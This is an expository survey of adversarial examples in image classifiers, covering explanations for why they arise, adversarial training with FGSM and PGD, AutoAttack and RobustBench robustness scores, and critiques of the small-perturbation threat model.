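An iterative gradient attack found perturbations that closely matched this formula. Their cosine similarity to it, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30, compared with about 0 for random directions. This match is expected because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores. A more informative comparison is a network without compression, which has as many hidden dimensions as classes. This network gave each class its own perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

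The same task suggests that attacks transfer because similar data can lead separate networks to the same weaknesses. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged 7 classes in 2 dimensions in different ways, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When a shared pattern of correlations linked all the classes, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

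The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output, and used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. With 2 dimensions for the 10 classes, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.89, but the network's accuracy on unperturbed images was only 58.7%. With 10 dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Without a narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 under a weak penalty on large weights and 0.79 under a strong penalty, which squeezed the activations into about 6 dimensions. Overlap between class directions seems to matter most in heavily compressed networks. It may also matter in earlier layers, but these measurements cover only the last one.

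### Which explanations fit together

Some of these mechanisms also work in classical models, while others need a deep network or at least a hidden layer.

| Explanation | Does it cover classical models? |
|---|---|
| Pockets | Not linear ones, whose boundary is flat |
| Stretching by layers | Yes, though a linear model has only one layer to stretch the input |
| Boundary tilting | Yes, and the direct evidence comes from linear support vector machines |
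| Concentration of measure | Yes, for any classifier, if the data are spread out enough |
| The 2026 convolutional theorem | No, only untrained convolutional networks |
| Large regions of high confidence | Yes for linear models, but not for radial-basis networks, which are confident only near their centres |
| Non-robust features | Yes, any model that can learn them |
| Superposition | Not two-class linear models, which have a single weight vector |

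The pocket account conflicts most directly with the others, because a flat boundary close to the data has a broad region of misclassified inputs beyond it. The boundary-tilting and non-robust-features accounts, however, can describe the same geometry. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two normally distributed classes with means $\pm\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The best classifier uses the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so it relies heavily on directions with little variance.

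Suppose one value in each image averages $\pm1$ depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages $\pm0.1$ with a standard deviation of 0.01. The weights are then 1 and 1,000. The boundary is tilted so that its perpendicular is about 84 degrees from the line between the class averages, and it passes only 0.1 from each average. But the second value separates the classes very well, because its two averages are 20 standard deviations apart. A steep tilt can thus come from learning a real pattern in the data as well as from overfitting. The relabelling experiment suggests that much of what networks learn in such directions also holds for new images, while adversarial bugs suggest that the overfitting Tanay and Griffin described may still play some part.

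Non-robust features and superposition are also compatible, but each can occur without the other. In the line task, a linear classifier relies on a faint brightness clue without any superposition. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, the labeling rule contains no hidden clue, and adversarial examples appear only when the network has to compress its classes into too few dimensions.

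## How small perturbations became the standard test of robustness

Security researchers had been attacking classifiers for nine years, and had their own workshops, when the 2013 paper on deep networks appeared. Most later work nevertheless focused on small-perturbation attacks on deep networks. In their survey, Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers from two years, and the total is now above 3,000, according to RobustBench, the public leaderboard.

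The finding was surprising, and the problem was also convenient to study. Someone who studies malware has to decide what an attacker may change and then check that each altered file still works, as Xu, Qi and Evans did in 2016. A study of small perturbations needs only a dataset, a norm and a limit on the size of the change. Researchers assume that changes within the limit preserve the true label, so they don't have to check the altered images. They can run the attacks with the same software they use to train the network. Everyone can download the same test images, so different groups can compare their results directly. Spam results depend on whose mail the researchers had, and they go out of date when spammers change their methods.

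### Training on the attacks

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tried training a network on its own adversarial examples. They mixed a pool of these examples into the MNIST training set and kept replacing a random part of the pool with new ones. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone. They saw an improvement only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. These error rates are for ordinary digits, so the experiment did not test whether the network had become harder to fool.

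FGSM made the idea cheap enough to use throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each image and the loss on its FGSM version:

$$\tfrac12\, J(x,y) + \tfrac12\, J\left(x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)),\,y\right).$$

Retraining cut the maxout network's error under FGSM to 17.9%, but the true error was probably higher. Examples made for the original network fooled the retrained one 19.6% of the time, more often than examples made with the retrained network's own gradients. An attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who does not, so FGSM was probably missing some of the network's mistakes. Networks retrained this way still fail against attacks that take several smaller steps.

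Aleksander Mądry and colleagues addressed this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) by combining the training and attack problems into one:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \text{loss}(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

The inner problem finds the worst perturbation of each image for the current network, and the outer problem adjusts the network to reduce the loss on those perturbed images. For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point within the limit and repeats the step

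$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size smaller than $\epsilon$, and $\Pi$ moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 out of 255 and $\epsilon$ is 8, it may vary from 92 to 108. With a random start at 105 and steps of 2, it moves to 107, then to 109, which $\Pi$ reduces to 108. If the changes to other pixels then reverse the sign of its gradient, it moves back to 106. FGSM would have moved it from 100 to 108 in a single step and stopped.

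The method had precursors in security research. Biggio and Roli point out that attacks using projected gradients already existed, including their own 2013 attack on PDF detectors, and that Dalvi and colleagues had retrained a spam filter against simulated attacks in 2004. For a linear support vector machine, the inner problem even has an exact solution. With the usual hinge loss and an L-infinity limit, the worst-case loss is

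$$\max\left(0,\ 1-y\,g(x)+\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\right),$$

so training against the attack amounts to penalising large weights. If the attacker instead has a limited total change, an L1 limit, the penalty becomes $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_\infty$, which depends only on the largest weight. That encourages the model to spread its weights evenly, which is what the designers of spam filters had been trying to do by hand.

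No such formula exists for a deep network, so training has to run the attack on every batch of images. Ten steps of PGD add ten forward and backward passes, so training takes about eleven times as much computation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite a range of 3 to 30 times. The network's robustness also depends on how well PGD finds the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues argued that it does so reliably, because runs from many random starting points ended with similarly high losses. This is reasonable evidence that other gradient attacks will not do much better, but not that PGD has found the worst perturbation.

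### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Mądry and colleagues' limit of 8/255 per pixel value became the standard for CIFAR-10, according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing. The usual measure is robust accuracy. In its ideal form it is the share of the $N$ test images that no permitted perturbation can make the network mislabel:

$$\frac1N\,\#\left\{\,i : C(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon\,\right\}.$$

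Researchers cannot try every perturbation, so they report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under the attacks they did try. As Salvatore and colleagues explain, this figure is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under all allowed perturbations, since further attacks can lower it but not raise it.

A small example in the software guide in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, tests an adversarially trained network on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 46 correctly before any attack and 29 after a standard PGD attack. A version of PGD that sets its step sizes automatically reduced this to 27, and adding a second version with a different loss reduced it to 26. The network's robust accuracy was 58%, 54% or 52%, depending on the attack.

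AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, was designed to remove that choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correct only if it survives all of them. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four:

- PGD with automatic step sizes, using the cross-entropy loss.
- The same attack aimed at particular wrong labels, using a loss based on differences between logits.
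- FAB, a minimum-distance attack, which succeeds if the perturbation it finds is within the limit.
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, using only the network's outputs.

The second and fourth attacks guard against flat gradients. In its basic form, the loss for the second is

$$-\,\frac{Z_y-\max_{i\ne y}Z_i}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)}},$$

where $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the fraction unchanged, so a network cannot stall this attack with very large logits, as defensive distillation stalled earlier ones. Square Attack needs no gradient at all.

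Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models and found that many of the published robust accuracies were more than ten percentage points too high. RobustBench, which they and others then built around AutoAttack, still lists four published defences whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is below 1.4%.

An upper bound on robust accuracy is most informative when there is also a lower bound. One small network on the leaderboard has a mathematical guarantee covering 32.24% of the test images, and it classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The leading networks are far more accurate but have no comparable guarantee.

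### Where the scores stand

The table shows how RobustBench's figures have changed. They date from spring 2026, but the leaderboard had largely stopped changing by then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found in July that the leaderboard's newest model dated from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives the same CIFAR-10 leader in June.

| Network | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
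|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, limit 8/255** | | |
| Ordinary WideResNet | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Extra unlabelled photographs (2019) | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 50 million synthetic images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million synthetic images (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| **ImageNet, limit 4/255** | | |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (2020) | 64.02% | 34.96% |
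| Swin-L transformer, current leader | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Ordinary networks still fail on every image under these attacks. The best networks trained for robustness now resist them on roughly three quarters of CIFAR-10 images and three fifths of ImageNet images, but on only 42.66% of images in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

Much of the improvement came from more training images, which other neural networks generated. Wu, Song and colleagues measured the effect on one vision transformer in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). The model kept 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack when trained only on CIFAR-10's own photographs, and 73.8% when nine tenths of the training images were synthetic. Its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. A larger transformer, trained for longer, scored 74.97% under AutoAttack,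 slightly above the best score on the RobustBench leaderboard, which does not list this model.

The ImageNet leaderboard is further out of date. In 2024, Wang, Li and colleagues had already reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at the same limit by training a billion-parameter model on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training with a one-step attack on images of half the usual width and height, then finished with a three-step attack on full-sized images. In a smaller trial, shrinking the images cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only 2 points. The large model was trained only against L-infinity attacks, but it also beat earlier models trained only against those attacks by about 14 points under L2 attacks and 13 under L1.

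More computing will probably not bring robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to 100%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the current leading model and fitted formulas for how robust accuracy grows with model size, data and the quality of synthetic images (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). The formulas predict slow growth, then a plateau at about 90%. From a small test with people, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer match their original labels.

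If that estimate is right, the assumption that made the test convenient fails for about a tenth of the images at the standard limit, so a network that kept the original label on every image would sometimes be wrong. However, the estimate comes from images that fooled one very robust network, and perturbations made with robust networks are more likely than most to change what people see.

Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Half of the comparisons used a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the same one, but all the ImageNet comparisons used the same architecture. Bunzel also gives larger gaps, such as 12 points on CIFAR-10,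 measured against the best ordinary model of any kind. These gaps also reflect differences in architecture and training data, so they are a better measure of the accuracy a user would give up than of the effect of adversarial training itself.

RobustBench's rankings cover only image classifiers. Researchers apply similar limits on perturbation size to models that take pictures and text, and the 2026 study of vision-language models described earlier used 8/255 and 16/255. But such a model can describe a picture in many ways, so researchers have to decide what counts as a wrong answer, which makes scores from different studies harder to compare.

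### How a score can still mislead

Because a standard attack is fixed, a defence can beat it without making the network more robust. A recent example is the second-placed CIFAR-10 model, which adds a component called MeanSparse to the leading network to remove small variations from its internal signals. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. A second evaluation adapted the attack to MeanSparse by replacing the component with a smoother approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 73.10%. MeanSparse had apparently made successful perturbations harder for AutoAttack to find, but had not made the network more robust.

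VanillaBench uses the AutoAttack figures, so it still ranks this model as the most robust. It also lists 62.12% robust accuracy for the MeanSparse model on ImageNet, while RobustBench now lists 58.92%. The robust accuracy of another CIFAR-10 defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators added adversarial examples made against the network it was based on.

RobustBench tries to limit such cases by excluding defences that have generally zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation for each input. Croce and colleagues say these features often make gradient attacks harder without making a model substantially more robust. They also invite attacks designed for particular models, and rank each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it.

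Small differences between scores mean little even when the attack is sound. The two leading ImageNet models are 0.12 points apart, which is six of the 5,000 test images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tested only a quarter of the CIFAR images to save computing, and its scores were about half a point above the leaderboard's, which is roughly the gap between the third and fourth models on CIFAR-10.

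Some researchers also examine the steps of an attack for evidence of robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small Fashion-MNIST networks, using 3,000 correctly classified images for each network. Two common diagnostics, how the loss rises and how steadily the gradient keeps its direction, looked similar in adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracy. The number of steps before the predicted label changed distinguished these networks better. The study used one small architecture and one dataset, so it is weak evidence about large models, but it is a good reason not to treat a smooth loss curve as proof of robustness.

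### Sensitivity or security?

Biggio and Roli object to the idea that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argue that the smallest change that flips a label measures a model's sensitivity, but that an attacker who may change an image by a certain amount has no reason to stop at the decision boundary. They recommend a security evaluation curve, which plots accuracy against attack strength.

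An average distance can hide how much robustness varies from image to image. Suppose the minimum perturbation that changes model A's prediction is 6/255 on every image, while for model B it is 2/255 on half the images and 10/255 on the other half. The average is 6/255 for both models.

| Limit on the perturbation | 0 | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 7/255 | 9/255 | 11/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
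| Accuracy of model A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy of model B | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

A is the better choice for someone who expects attacks of up to 5/255, and B for someone who expects 8/255. The curves of real models cross too. On the Japanese characters described earlier, a WideResNet beat a kernel machine at 8/255 but lost to it at 20/255.

The fault lies in the averaging, however, more than in the minimum-distance attack. If $\rho_i$ is the smallest perturbation that makes a model mislabel image $i$, the accuracy at any limit $\epsilon$ is simply the share of images with $\rho_i>\epsilon$. Someone who has found the true minimum for every image therefore has the whole curve, and the average is the area under it:

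$$\frac1N\sum_i\rho_i=\int_0^\infty \text{accuracy}(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon .$$

The minimum distances don't show how confident the mistakes could become, which matters if the system can reject doubtful inputs. Biggio and Roli describe a robot that recognised 28 kinds of household object and could reject any picture whose internal features were far from those of all its training examples. This defence worked against small perturbations. Larger ones made the features indistinguishable from those of the target object, although the picture still looked nothing like that object. A test that stopped at the smallest successful change would have missed this failure.

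RobustBench fixes the perturbation limit and counts mistakes, so it avoids the problem of averages. But it reports accuracy at only one limit for each norm and dataset, and a ranking at 8/255 may not hold at 4/255 or 16/255.

A broader objection is that real attackers seldom need invisible changes. Justin Gilmer and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, made this case in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They argued that most papers on defences study an abstract game with no connection to a specific security problem, and they found no convincing case in which an attacker had to make an altered input indistinguishable from the original. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. The spam and malware attackers described earlier didn't need invisible changes either.

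Defenders of the test can accept all of this and still regard robustness to small perturbations as a minimum requirement. An attacker who is allowed to make visible changes can also make invisible ones, so a model that fails under the tighter limit fails under the looser one too. A model that gives different answers for pictures people cannot tell apart also has a fault, whether or not anyone exploits it. To explain why this kind of robustness is still interesting, RobustBench mostly cites other benefits, such as networks that adapt better to new tasks and are easier to interpret.

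Passing the test does not guarantee robustness to other changes. In an example from RobustBench's software guide, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Training against small perturbations can therefore make a network much worse at handling fog, which is more likely than an attack on the road. Croce and colleagues add that adversarial training does help on average across the full set of artificial corruptions for CIFAR-10, which also includes noise and blur.
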